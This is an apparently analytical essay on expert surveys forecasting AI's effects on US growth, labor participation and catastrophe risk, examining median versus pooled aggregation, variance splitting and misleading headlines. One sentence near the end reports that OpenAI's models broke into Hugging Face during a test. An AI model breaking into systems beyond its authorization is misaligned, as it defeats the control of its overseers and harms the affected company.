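The estimate of 10 million lost jobs in the study's abstract starts from a participation rate of 62% in February 2026. The median forecast for 2050 is 55.0% under rapid progress, a fall of 7 points, and 59.2% under slow progress, a fall of 2.8 points. Karger and colleagues assume that demographics and other trends would cause the 2.8-point fall with little contribution from AI, and they attribute the remaining 4.2 points to AI. About 270 million Americans are civilians aged 16 or over who don't live in institutions such as prisons, and 4.2% of them is 11.3 million people. Karger and colleagues round this down to 10 million because the estimate is so rough.

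These are people who have left the labor force or never joined it. The figure is not strictly a count of jobs, because someone who loses her job and looks for another still counts as participating. After also accounting for the forecast unemployment rates of 6% and 5%, the gap in employment is about 12 million people.

Subtracting one scenario's median forecast from another's also doesn't give the median economist's view of what AI would do. In an invented example with three economists, the first forecasts 62% participation under slow progress and 60% under rapid progress, the second 59% and 50%, and the third 55% for both. The group medians are 59% and 55%, a gap of 4 points. But the economists expect rapid progress to lower participation by 2, 9 and 0 points relative to slow progress, and the median of those is 2. Karger and colleagues have each economist's forecasts, so they could calculate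 each economist's difference first and then take the median.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. AI already does useful work in the slow scenario, so a comparison with no AI progress might give a larger loss. The population will probably also grow by 2050, which is why the authors call their estimate conservative. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62.2% in 2050, three points above the economists' forecast for slow progress. Measured from that baseline, the loss under rapid progress would be more than 19 million people. The economists' unconditional forecast is 58.3%, only 0.9 points below their forecast for slow progress, or 2.4 million people. For someone who doesn't know how fast AI will progress, 2.4 million is the figure to compare with the 10 million.

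The largest problem is that, as the authors concede, worlds with rapid progress probably differ from slow ones in more than AI. For example, if a shortage of workers pushes firms to invest in automation, low participation will accompany rapid progress partly because it helped cause that progress. Governments would also behave differently. Some respondents wrote that a universal basic income would become inevitable under rapid progress, and the median economist thought paying every adult $1,000 a month would lower participation by 2 percentage points in 2030. Some of the people missing from the labor force in the rapid scenario could therefore have left because they no longer needed to work, rather than because they lost their jobs.

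The survey's policy questions avoid most of this difficulty because the answers are estimates of what each policy would cause. Karger and colleagues told respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to ignore the political and other conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. Otherwise, a forecast of participation assuming a federal job guarantee could be misleadingly low, because Congress would be most likely to pass one during a slump. The median economist thought a guarantee would raise participation in 2030 by 1 point unconditionally and by 2 points under rapid progress.

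A similar question about AI might be how much participation would change under faster AI progress if population, trade and government policy stayed on the course the economist expects. That would be harder to answer, and nobody could check the answer against a statistic. But anyone who wants to say how many jobs AI would destroy needs to answer something like it.

### The verdict comes after the growth

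The near-term growth forecasts are also hard to interpret because the imagined experts judge AI progress only after the growth has happened. Growth may therefore have affected AI progress, in addition to AI progress affecting growth.

A banking crisis in 2027 could cut both growth and funding for AI companies. Experts in 2030 would then be more likely to call AI progress slow, but slow progress wouldn't have caused the low growth. A careful forecaster should include crises like this in her forecast for slow progress. Her forecast for rapid progress should likewise include the years of high profits and cheap capital that would make it affordable.

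Spending on AI also counts toward GDP directly, regardless of what the resulting systems can do. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested $448 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of US GDP. If that share doubled over five years and nothing else changed, the increase would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, nearly a quarter of the 1.3-point gap between the economists' forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios. The true contribution would be smaller, because companies import much of the equipment and build some of the data centers abroad.

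This problem affects the forecasts for 2045 to 2049 less, since a boom in the 2040s can't have caused progress in the 2020s. Lasting differences between countries, such as better institutions or a longer peace, could still affect both.

### Why the economists expect so little growth

The economists think AI will more likely than not reach at least the moderate scenario by 2030, yet their unconditional growth forecast for the late 2020s is 2.5%, a tenth of a percentage point above recent growth. That is still higher than eight of the nine other forecasts for the period that Karger and colleagues collected. Those eight lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. Two other forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

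Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity statistics after they became available. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist in the same survey expects generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

Many also mentioned physical limits on energy, chips and data center construction. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. Others expected an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of AI's contribution. A few thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth by causing mass withdrawal from work, social unrest or a catastrophe. Economists who forecast high growth tended to stress scientific breakthroughs instead.

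These arguments explain the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. Firms can't reorganize a factory in a few months, so even extremely capable AI in 2030 would have little time to raise growth before the first forecast period ends. By the late 2040s, firms would have had at least fifteen years to adopt it, and utilities would have had time to build power plants. Yet the median growth forecast under rapid progress rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The 90th percentile rises more, from 5.5% to 7.0%, so the economists allow for a larger effect.

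Some economic models give far higher figures. Karger and colleagues cite a 2021 report by Tom Davidson that discusses growth of around 30% a year, and a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can do what most workers do. The main mechanism is a feedback loop that arises if AI can do research as well as produce goods. A richer economy can run more AI researchers, whose discoveries make it richer still, so growth speeds up instead of settling at a steady rate. The rapid scenario includes automated researchers, so it seems to meet the condition for this loop.

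The economists defend their skepticism with a plausible argument that growth depends on whatever remains scarce. If AI designs a thousand new drugs but clinical trials still take years, the trials limit how quickly those drugs reach patients. Some economists also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. That history would count strongly against most forecasts, but it counts less here because no economy has had the kind of workers the scenario describes. Growth would depend mainly on how many tasks AI couldn't do and how far people could avoid those tasks. In the scenario, AI could do nearly every task except those that law or custom reserves for humans.

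Less dramatic estimates also suggest that the economists may have been too cautious. The median economist expects total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital that go into it, to grow by 1.0% a year to 2030 under slow progress and 2.0% under rapid progress. That one-point difference is within the range of 0.5 to 1.3 points that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in 2024 for AI's contribution, based on the tasks that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with supporting software. It would be odd if AI that surpasses people at most things added no more than that in the long run, yet the economists' gap for 2050 is 1.4 points, barely above the top of the range. However, other estimates for current AI are much lower. Daron Acemoglu's is about 0.07 points a year, and an economist who started from that figure would consider one extra point a very large effect.

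### Anchoring

Karger and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may also have been modest because the survey anchored people to the past. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Respondents saw a chart of historical data next to each question. The instructions for the growth question also included a worked example, in which growth of 2.5% one year and 2.9% the next comes to about 2.7% a year. Someone who has just read this example and seen four decades of growth mostly between 0% and 5% may hesitate to forecast 12%.

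Anchoring on the chart would tend to pull the conditional forecasts toward history and toward one another, so the study could understate how much economists think AI progress matters. But history is also evidence, and a good forecaster who had never seen the chart would look up the same numbers. Superforecasters named historical growth as the main driver of their forecasts. Researchers could show the chart to a random half of respondents and compare the answers to separate anchoring from a sensible use of history. If the half without the chart gave much higher forecasts for rapid progress but about the same forecasts for slow progress, anchoring would be a serious concern.

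### A headline without its condition

The study's most striking figures are all conditional on rapid AI progress, a condition that is easily lost in reporting. A short piece in Semafor's newsletter, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026), opens with the claim that US economists predict substantial gains and significant job losses "as AI takes off." The words "under the fastest scenarios" don't appear until the next paragraph, and the piece doesn't mention that economists gave the fastest scenario a 14% chance.

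Economists' unconditional forecast is growth of 2.5%, compared with 2.4% recently, and a fall in participation of 1.6 points by 2030, much of which they would expect even with slow AI progress. Somebody who reads only the headline will think that they expect a boom. One could defend "higher GDP growth" because 2.5% is above most official forecasts, but not "substantial economic gains".

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* reproduces the researchers' announcement. In it, they say that economists foresee no dramatic break from economic trends, then introduce the larger figures as forecasts for a world of extremely rapid progress. The figures appear in a list below that sentence, so anyone who copies only the list will leave out the condition, as the headline did. The first item compares growth of 3.5% with 2.4% in 2025. The more useful comparison is with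 the economists' other forecasts for the same years, which are 2.5% unconditionally and 2.0% under slow progress.

In the abstract, Karger and colleagues put growth under rapid progress at around 4%, which is the 2050 median for economists and AI experts together. Economists alone forecast 3.5% for 2050 and 3.3% for 2030 under the same scenario. All three figures are correct, but readers can confuse them unless each is quoted with its year and group as well as the scenario.

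## Combining the answers and locating the disagreement

Every expert in the economists' study gave three scenario probabilities that add up to 100%. The medians across all 121 experts (the 69 economists and 52 AI experts) are 30% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 10% for rapid, which add up to 90%. The medians need not add up to 100%, because Karger and colleagues took each one separately and the middle answers can come from different people.

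Averages don't have this problem, because if everybody's probabilities add up to 100%, the group's averages do too. But a few high answers can pull an average up, as they did for the probability that economists gave to rapid progress.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the average with an example in which one expert gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and a reader has no idea which to trust. The average is 5.5%. A popular alternative, the geometric mean of the two odds (1 to 9 and 1 to 99), gives about 3.2%, which the post calls a bad answer. By the same argument, a reader who can't tell which economists to trust should use their average for rapid progress, 14%, rather than their median, 10%. But a reader who suspects the highest answers came from people who misread the question has a reason to prefer the median.

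### Checking a group against the formula

The formula for combining scenarios can also fail for medians. The economists' median growth forecasts nearly satisfy it, but the medians of three invented forecasters don't. "Slower" here means slow or moderate progress.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid | Growth if slower | Growth if rapid | Unconditional growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10% | 2% | 7% | 2.5% |
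| Ben | 10% | 2% | 8% | 2.6% |
| Cleo | 70% | 2% | 3% | 2.7% |
| Group | 30% (average) | 2% (median) | 7% (median) | 2.6% (median) |

All three are coherent, and they almost agree about growth. But combining the group's figures gives growth of 3.5% (70% × 2% + 30% × 7%), well above anyone's forecast. Ana and Ben think rapid progress is unlikely but would transform the economy, while Cleo thinks it is likely but would have little effect. The calculation combines Cleo's high probability with Ana's high growth rate, although nobody in the group holds both views.

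Among the real economists, there is little connection between how likely they think rapid progress is and how much growth they expect from it. Karger and colleagues split the economists at the median probability of rapid progress. The 37 at or below it have a median forecast of 3.5% growth to 2030 if progress is rapid, compared with 3.3% for the 29 above it. For 2050 the order reverses, with 3.3% for the first group and 4.0% for the second. This weak connection helps explain why the economists' medians fit the formula so well.

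### Combining ranges

Karger and colleagues combined the economists' ranges in two ways. For the main results, they took the weighted median of each percentile separately. To study disagreement, they fitted a probability distribution to each person's three answers, using a normal (bell-shaped) curve for growth, and averaged these into a pooled distribution. Drawing from the pooled distribution is the same as picking an economist at random and then drawing a growth rate from her distribution.

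The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles for growth are 1% and 3%, and another's are 5% and 7%. With two forecasters, the median is the midpoint, so the combined range is 3% to 5%. Its center is 4%, a rate both forecasters consider very unlikely. If both have normal distributions, the pooled distribution has two peaks, and its 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.3% and 6.7%. The narrower range measures how uncertain a typical forecaster is, while the wider one also includes the disagreement between them.

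The economists disagree less than that, so their two sets of ranges are closer together:

| Economists' 10th to 90th percentile | Median of each percentile | Pooled distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth to 2030, unconditional | 1.0–4.0% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid | 1.2–5.5% | 1.2–6.4% |
| Participation in 2030, unconditional | 57.3–65.0% | 56.9–65.2% |
| Participation in 2030, rapid | 54.7–62.3% | 53.1–64.4% |
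| Participation in 2050, rapid | 45.5–61.0% | 44.8–64.7% |

The pooled distribution also gives about one chance in seven that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050 if progress is rapid. Readers can't get a probability like this from the main results, which consist only of medians.

Researchers disagree about which method predicts better. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared pooled distributions with averages of percentiles. Both have the same mean, but the average of percentiles always has the lower variance. It also did better on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll about the near future of the US economy. Karger and colleagues cite this result in support of their main method, although they take medians of percentiles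 rather than averages. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* studies a method closer to theirs and finds that it is better calibrated than a pooled distribution if the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.

*Combining Probability Forecasts*, a 2010 paper by Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting that Karger and colleagues cite, shows that pooling well-calibrated forecasts by averaging them gives a miscalibrated result. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence both give an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. Each one's evidence makes rain four times as likely as no rain, so the two together make it sixteen times as likely, a chance of 94%. The average is still 80%, which is too cautious. When the forecasts are distributions,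 pooling usually makes the combined range too wide.

Narrow ranges can also reflect overconfidence. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested averages of percentiles on data from 49 studies of expert judgment. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of the averages in 28 studies, when about two or three rejections would be expected if the averages were accurate.

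The assumption of independent evidence is hard to believe for the economists, because they saw the same chart of past growth and many cited the same history of electricity and computers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the two weather forecasters. A government preparing for rapid progress would be safer using the pooled range, while the medians are better for someone who wants to know what a typical economist thinks. The success of narrow ranges in forecasting ordinary growth and inflation is little evidence that they would work for an economy in which AI can run a film studio.

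### Whose forecast counts if progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues illustrate their analysis with two hypothetical forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2.0% if progress is slower. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if progress is slower. If progress is rapid, how much growth should someone who has heard both forecasters expect?

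The simple average of the two forecasts for rapid progress is 7.0%, while the pooled distribution gives 7.6%. If we draw 50 times from A's beliefs and 50 times from B's, rapid progress comes up on average in 20 of A's draws and 5 of B's. A therefore accounts for 80% of the rapid cases, and the mean is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6% = 7.6%. Pooling weights each person's forecast for a scenario by the probability she gave that scenario.

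Only this weighting agrees with the formula. A's unconditional forecast is 4.4% and B's is 2.76%, so their average is 3.58%. The weighted mean for slower progress is 2.24%, and 25% × 7.6% + 75% × 2.24% is also 3.58%. Using simple averages of the conditional forecasts gives 3.4%, which is too low.

Bayes' rule gives another reason to prefer 7.6%. If a reader initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be right about the world, then rapid progress is evidence for A, who gave it four times the probability that B did. The reader should now think A is four times as likely as B to be right, and weight their growth forecasts four to one.

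But this assumes that being right about AI makes someone more likely to be right about the economy. B might be an excellent growth economist who knows little about AI. If so, her mistake about AI is no reason to ignore her growth forecast, and the reader should stay with 7.0%. Probability weights would nearly exclude a forecaster who gave rapid progress a 1% chance, and entirely exclude one who gave it none, however well they understood the economy. On the other hand, people who consider a scenario absurd may not have thought hard about what would follow from it.

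The simple average (or the median) is also right if the question is what economists believe about the effects of rapid progress, because the doubters are as much a part of the profession as everyone else.

Karger and colleagues use both approaches. Their headline forecast of 3.3% doesn't depend on how likely each economist thinks rapid progress is. The pooled distribution for rapid progress weights economists by that probability, so one who gives rapid progress a 20% chance (the 75th percentile) counts about three times as much as one who gives it 6.7% (the 25th). The pooled median is 3.4%. The choice of approach makes little difference here, but it would matter a lot in a group like Ana, Ben and Cleo.

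### Splitting the variance

Economists who give different growth forecasts may disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what it will do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement matters by splitting up the variance of the pooled distribution. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It obeys the law of total variance:

V[Y] = E[V(Y given R)] + V(E[Y given R])

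Y is growth, and R is the scenario, either rapid or slower progress. E[V(Y given R)] is the average variance that remains once the scenario is known, and V(E[Y given R]) is the variance from the difference between the scenarios' mean growth rates. Each term splits again into a part within forecasters, which reflects each person's own uncertainty, and a part between forecasters, which reflects their disagreement.

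We also need A's and B's uncertainty within each scenario. Both forecasts have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 points for rapid progress and 0.6 for slower progress. The pooled probability of rapid progress is 25%, so the average variance of a single forecaster's forecast within a scenario is 25% × 0.81 + 75% × 0.36 = 0.47.

A and B also expect different growth in the same scenario. If progress is rapid, A expects 8% and B expects 6%. Their weighted mean is 7.6%, and the variance around it is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. If progress is slower, the variance of their means is 0.04. Weighting the two variances by 25% and 75% gives an average of 0.19.

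What remains depends on the gap between the pooled means for the two scenarios, which is 7.6 − 2.24 = 5.36 points. If p is a person's probability of rapid progress, then:

Between scenarios, within forecasters = average of p(1 − p) × gap²

Between scenarios, between forecasters = variance of p × gap²

If we use the pooled mean for each scenario, someone with probability p expects growth equal to the slower mean plus p × gap. Two people whose probabilities differ by ten percentage points therefore differ by a tenth of the gap in expected growth. Variance is based on squared differences, so disagreement about p contributes the variance of p times the gap squared. A and B's probabilities of 40% and 10% have a variance of 0.15², or 0.0225, which gives 0.65 when multiplied by 5.36². The average of p(1 − p) is 0.165, which gives 4.74 when multiplied by the same number. The four parts add up to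 a total variance of 6.05.

The table shows each part as a share of the total, along with the results for the real economists.

| Part of the variance | What it measures | A and B | Economists, growth to 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within scenario, within forecasters | Uncertainty about growth when the scenario is known | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Within scenario, between forecasters | Disagreement about growth in the same scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
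| Between scenarios, within forecasters | Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Between scenarios, between forecasters | Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress | 11% | 0.3% |

For A and B, the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance, so learning how fast AI had progressed would remove most of their uncertainty about growth. For the economists, it accounts for 5.1%. The standard deviation of their pooled distribution is 1.49 points, which falls only to 1.36 if they learn that progress won't be rapid and rises to 1.98 if they learn that it will.

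### Is the argument about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in a 2025 post, *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth*, that forecasters differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become, and much less in how quickly they think firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human services. Karger and colleagues find the opposite. For growth to 2030, they attribute 16.1% of the variance to disagreement within scenarios and 0.3% to disagreement about the chance of rapid progress.

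The simplest evidence for their view, which doesn't require any fitted curves, is that economists' growth forecasts vary more when they all assume rapid AI progress. The middle half of forecasts runs from 2.0% to 3.0% unconditionally, and from 2.9% to 4.5% assuming rapid progress. If economists disagreed only about AI progress, assuming the same progress should bring their forecasts closer together.

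The 0.3% figure is less informative than it looks. The study's published shares and standard deviations imply that expected growth is only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than under slower progress. They also imply that the economists' probabilities of rapid progress average about 12.7%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Multiplying 0.08² by the squared growth gap of about 1 gives roughly 0.006, which is about 0.3% of the total variance of 2.2.

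With a gap this small, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress could not have explained as much of the variance as disagreement within scenarios. For the same average probability, disagreement would have been greatest if about one economist in eight had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it wouldn't happen. Even then, with the same gap, it would have accounted for only 5.1% of the variance, less than a third of the share for disagreement within scenarios. With the economists' actual spread of probabilities, the gap would have to be about 7 points for the two kinds of disagreement to matter equally.

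This doesn't make the calculation wrong. If rapid progress would raise growth by only one point, people who disagree about its probability have little reason to disagree about growth. But the economists still disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them give slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter give it 60% or more.

A comparison with LEAP supports the same point. LEAP ran a shortened version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the economists' study. But the median unconditional growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys. This isn't a clean test because the respondents were different people, but with a one-point gap in forecast growth between scenarios, raising the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points should add only 0.1 points to the unconditional forecast.

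### What else counts as economics

The 16.1% also includes disagreement about things other than AI's effects. Suppose one economist forecasts 1.5% growth in every scenario because she expects immigration to fall, and another forecasts 3% in every scenario because he doesn't. They agree that AI progress makes no difference to growth, but all of their disagreement counts as disagreement within scenarios. In the study's results for 2030, 10.5 of the 16.1 percentage points come from disagreement under slower progress. For participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance, including 32.2 points from disagreement under slower progress.

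The abstract attributes the disagreement primarily to "different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI systems", but these shares can't establish that. A better measure would be how much economists differ in the change they expect between scenarios. Slower progress has a large share partly because it is so much more likely. Still, the published figures imply that economists' mean forecasts have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point for rapid progress and 0.5 points for slower progress, so assuming highly capable AI does seem to add disagreement.

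The calculation also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The survey asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the unconditional forecast and the forecast under rapid progress, so Karger and colleagues combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario and worked out its mean and variance from the other answers. Suppose two economists both expect 2.0% growth under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. One gives these scenarios chances of 60% and 30%, and the other gives them 17% and 65%. Their forecasts for the combined scenario are 2.2% and about 2.5%, and the calculation treats this difference as economic even though they disagree only about AI. If half of all economists answered like the first and half like the second, the difference would account for a little under 1% of the variance. That is more than the reported share for disagreement about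 AI, but far too little to overturn the result.

The study's method of calculating the combined scenario also excludes some people. If someone gives rapid progress a high probability and a very wide range of outcomes but has a narrow unconditional range, the calculation produces a negative variance for slower progress, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues dropped such answers, about 7% of the economists' distributions for growth to 2030. The remaining group gave rapid progress an average probability of about 12.7%, compared with 14.0% in the full sample, so the exclusions at different stages seem to have removed people who thought rapid progress more likely than average.

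Karger and colleagues acknowledge that economists may have pictured different AI systems when they read the same scenario, because each scenario combines several abilities and covers a wide range of progress. The calculation treats any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics.

The authors think this had a limited effect because most people who departed from the text did so in the same direction, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics. But they could still have differed in how far they departed from it. The same uncertainty applies to another result in the study. The median forecast for participation in 2050 is 46.6% among economists who expect growth of at least 5% to 2030 under rapid progress, and 58% among the rest. The high-growth group may believe that machines replace workers more easily, or they may be imagining more capable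 machines.

The problem is worse for 2050, because respondents had to imagine AI's progress after 2030 for themselves, and any disagreement about it also counts as disagreement within a scenario. This could partly explain why that share rises between 2030 and 2050, from 16.1% to 19.4% for growth and from 11.6% to 39.7% for participation. The case against Cunningham is therefore stronger for 2030 than for 2050, although the study emphasizes long-run outcomes when describing its disagreement with him.

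Finally, the result depends on who took the survey and how extreme forecasts were handled. Karger and colleagues say that their sample may not include the most extreme views found in the AI industry. They also limited growth in the pooled distributions to 10% a year, so that a few very high forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. Someone who expects 30% growth therefore counts as expecting 10%. Removing the limit would increase both kinds of disagreement, because this person would differ from most economists about growth under rapid progress and probably also about how likely rapid progress is.

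A and B show what the results could look like in a group that expects more from AI. They disagree about growth under rapid progress by two points, more than most of the economists do. Yet disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11% of the variance in their forecasts, compared with 3.1% for disagreement within scenarios. Cunningham could be right about people who believe that very capable AI would transform the economy and argue about when it will arrive. Most of the economists in the study don't believe it would. Even assuming rapid progress, three quarters of them forecast growth of less than 5% a year to 2030, so their disagreement with people who expect explosive growth can't be only about how soon very capable AI will arrive.

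## Catastrophe and cybercrime forecasts under slow and rapid progress

From May 19 to June 10, 2026, LEAP's ninth wave asked experts, superforecasters and the public about the dangers of AI, again using the slow and rapid scenarios. The panel started in 2025 with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, counts an event as a global catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Today that would be more than 800 million people. For comparison, the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population.

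The table shows the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe from AI. The column with no scenario comes from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article about the survey.

| Catastrophe by | Slow | No scenario assumed | Rapid | Rapid ÷ slow | Rapid − slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
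| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

Superforecasters were less worried. With no scenario assumed, their medians were 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100.

### The "5x" headline

FRI reports "a roughly 5x increase" in the probability of catastrophe under rapid progress compared with slow progress, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. By 2030, the probability is 12.5 times as high, but the difference is less than one percentage point. The fivefold increase by 2100 is a difference of eight points. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know the difference in percentage points, since a large multiple of a tiny risk can still be tiny. The 2030 ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, and would have been 10 if the median for slow progress had been 0.1% instead of 0.08%.

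The effect of assuming rapid progress looks much smaller when the baseline is a forecast that assumes no scenario, because that forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress. This seems to be the baseline behind Insider.gr's report that both groups' probabilities roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. For the median expert, the increase on that baseline is twofold by 2100, 2.5-fold by 2050 and 3.3-fold by 2030. If the superforecasters' 2.4% doubled, it would be about 5%, half the experts' figure. For someone who doesn't yet know how fast AI will progress, the doubling is the better measure of how much more worried to be on learning that progress will be rapid.

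Readers can't calculate an unconditional risk from the slow and rapid figures alone. A forecaster who expects a 2% risk by 2100 under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress could give any overall figure between the two, depending on how likely she thinks each scenario is and how dangerous she thinks moderate progress would be. If she thinks moderate progress would be the most dangerous, her overall figure could be above 10%.

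Scenario probabilities narrow the range. Suppose she shares the economists' average probabilities of 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. Her overall risk by 2100 is then between 3.1%, if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 6.9%, if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. The experts' actual median of 5% falls within this range and would imply a risk of about 6% under moderate progress. The formula for combining scenarios holds exactly for each person here, because the probability of a yes-or-no event is also its expected value. It is only a rough check on the group, because LEAP's experts are not the same people as the economists and the formula need not hold for medians. LEAP's own early scenario figures would be no better as weights because, as titotal pointed out, they are forecasts of how panelists will vote.

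Readers can also use this calculation to update the overall risk without a new survey. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report in which METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how convincing it is. Suppose a reader accepts the conclusion and changes her probabilities to 15% for slow progress, 35% for moderate and 50% for rapid. With risks of 2%, 6% and 10% in those scenarios, her estimate of the overall risk by 2100 rises from 5% to 7.4%.

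Forecasters may give rapid progress too low a probability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk*, which scored an earlier tournament on 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and both underestimated AI progress. Giving rapid progress a higher probability would raise the forecast of overall risk but leave the forecast of risk assuming rapid progress unchanged.

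However, different expectations about the pace of AI progress don't explain all the disagreement about catastrophe. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives only a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050. Hubinger must therefore disagree with the median expert about how dangerous very capable AI is, not only about when it will arrive.

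### Dividing one median by another

The fivefold increase is a ratio of medians. Like the gap between medians behind the ten million lost jobs, it can be very different from what a typical expert expects. Three invented forecasters have the same medians for 2100 as the real experts:

| Forecaster | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dina | 0.1% | 10% | 100-fold |
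| Emil | 2% | 3% | 1.5-fold |
| Faye | 10% | 20% | 2-fold |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 2-fold |

Dividing the median risks gives a fivefold increase, which no one in the group expects. The median of the three increases is twofold.

FRI did use individual ratios to estimate AI's share of the total risk. It asked for the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause and divided each respondent's estimate of the AI risk by their estimate of the total. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Under rapid progress, the median estimates by 2100 were 10% for AI risk and 15% for total risk. The ratio of those medians is also 67%, but it can differ from the median of the individual ratios.

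A rise in AI's share of the risk doesn't show what happens to the other risks. Someone who puts the risk from other causes at 5% in both scenarios, and AI's share at 67% and 30%, must put the AI risk at about 10% and 2%. These match the experts' medians, so the published figures are consistent with the belief that AI progress would neither raise nor lower the danger from everything else. That belief would be surprising, since AI that can find cancer cures might also be able to stop a pandemic. FRI announced that its next wave would cover AI's benefits, which might show whether experts expect this kind of protection.

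The share also depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some respondents with high shares wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If a government used AI to plan a nuclear strike, the first group might attribute the deaths to AI and the second might not, even if they agreed on how likely the strike was.

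### A catastrophe before the verdict

Experts will judge at the end of 2030 which scenario applies, so a catastrophe before then could change their verdict. Booms and banking crises raise the same problem for growth forecasts, but a disaster that killed 800 million people could end AI development altogether.

A hypothetical forecaster gives slow progress a 40% chance and rapid progress a 15% chance. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0.3% and thinks it could happen only if AI were advancing very fast. If the experts would call progress rapid after any such catastrophe, her risk is 2% given rapid progress and zero given slow progress. If instead a third of these catastrophes would destroy so many data centers, or lead to such strict bans, that the surviving experts would call progress slow, her risks are 1.3% and 0.25%, a ratio of about five, even though her view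 of the danger is the same. The median expert gave a risk of only 0.08% for slow progress, so most respondents probably thought disasters of this kind were very rare or didn't consider them.

Smaller incidents can have a similar effect. In late July 2026, as Insider.gr recounts, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and by September the head of Anthropic was calling for slower development. The median expert in LEAP gives a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If alarming incidents lead governments and companies to slow down, the worlds that still reach the rapid scenario will more often be ones without such incidents. The risk given rapid progress would then be lower than the risk of continuing at that pace regardless of incidents. On the other hand, rapid progress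 might come from an arms race between states that would be dangerous even without AI. FRI is right to say only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

The forecasts for 2100 have a different timing problem. A world where progress is slow until 2030 could still reach the rapid scenario's capabilities by 2040, leaving the rest of the century for harm to occur. Respondents in LEAP's previous wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive. Yet the median expert puts the risk by 2100 at only 2% if progress is slow until 2030. This makes sense if a few more years of preparation would remove most of the danger. The written reasons give that view some support, since both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves policy and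 society less time to adapt. But a respondent who assumed progress would stay slow all century would give the same answer.

### How much a very small probability tells us

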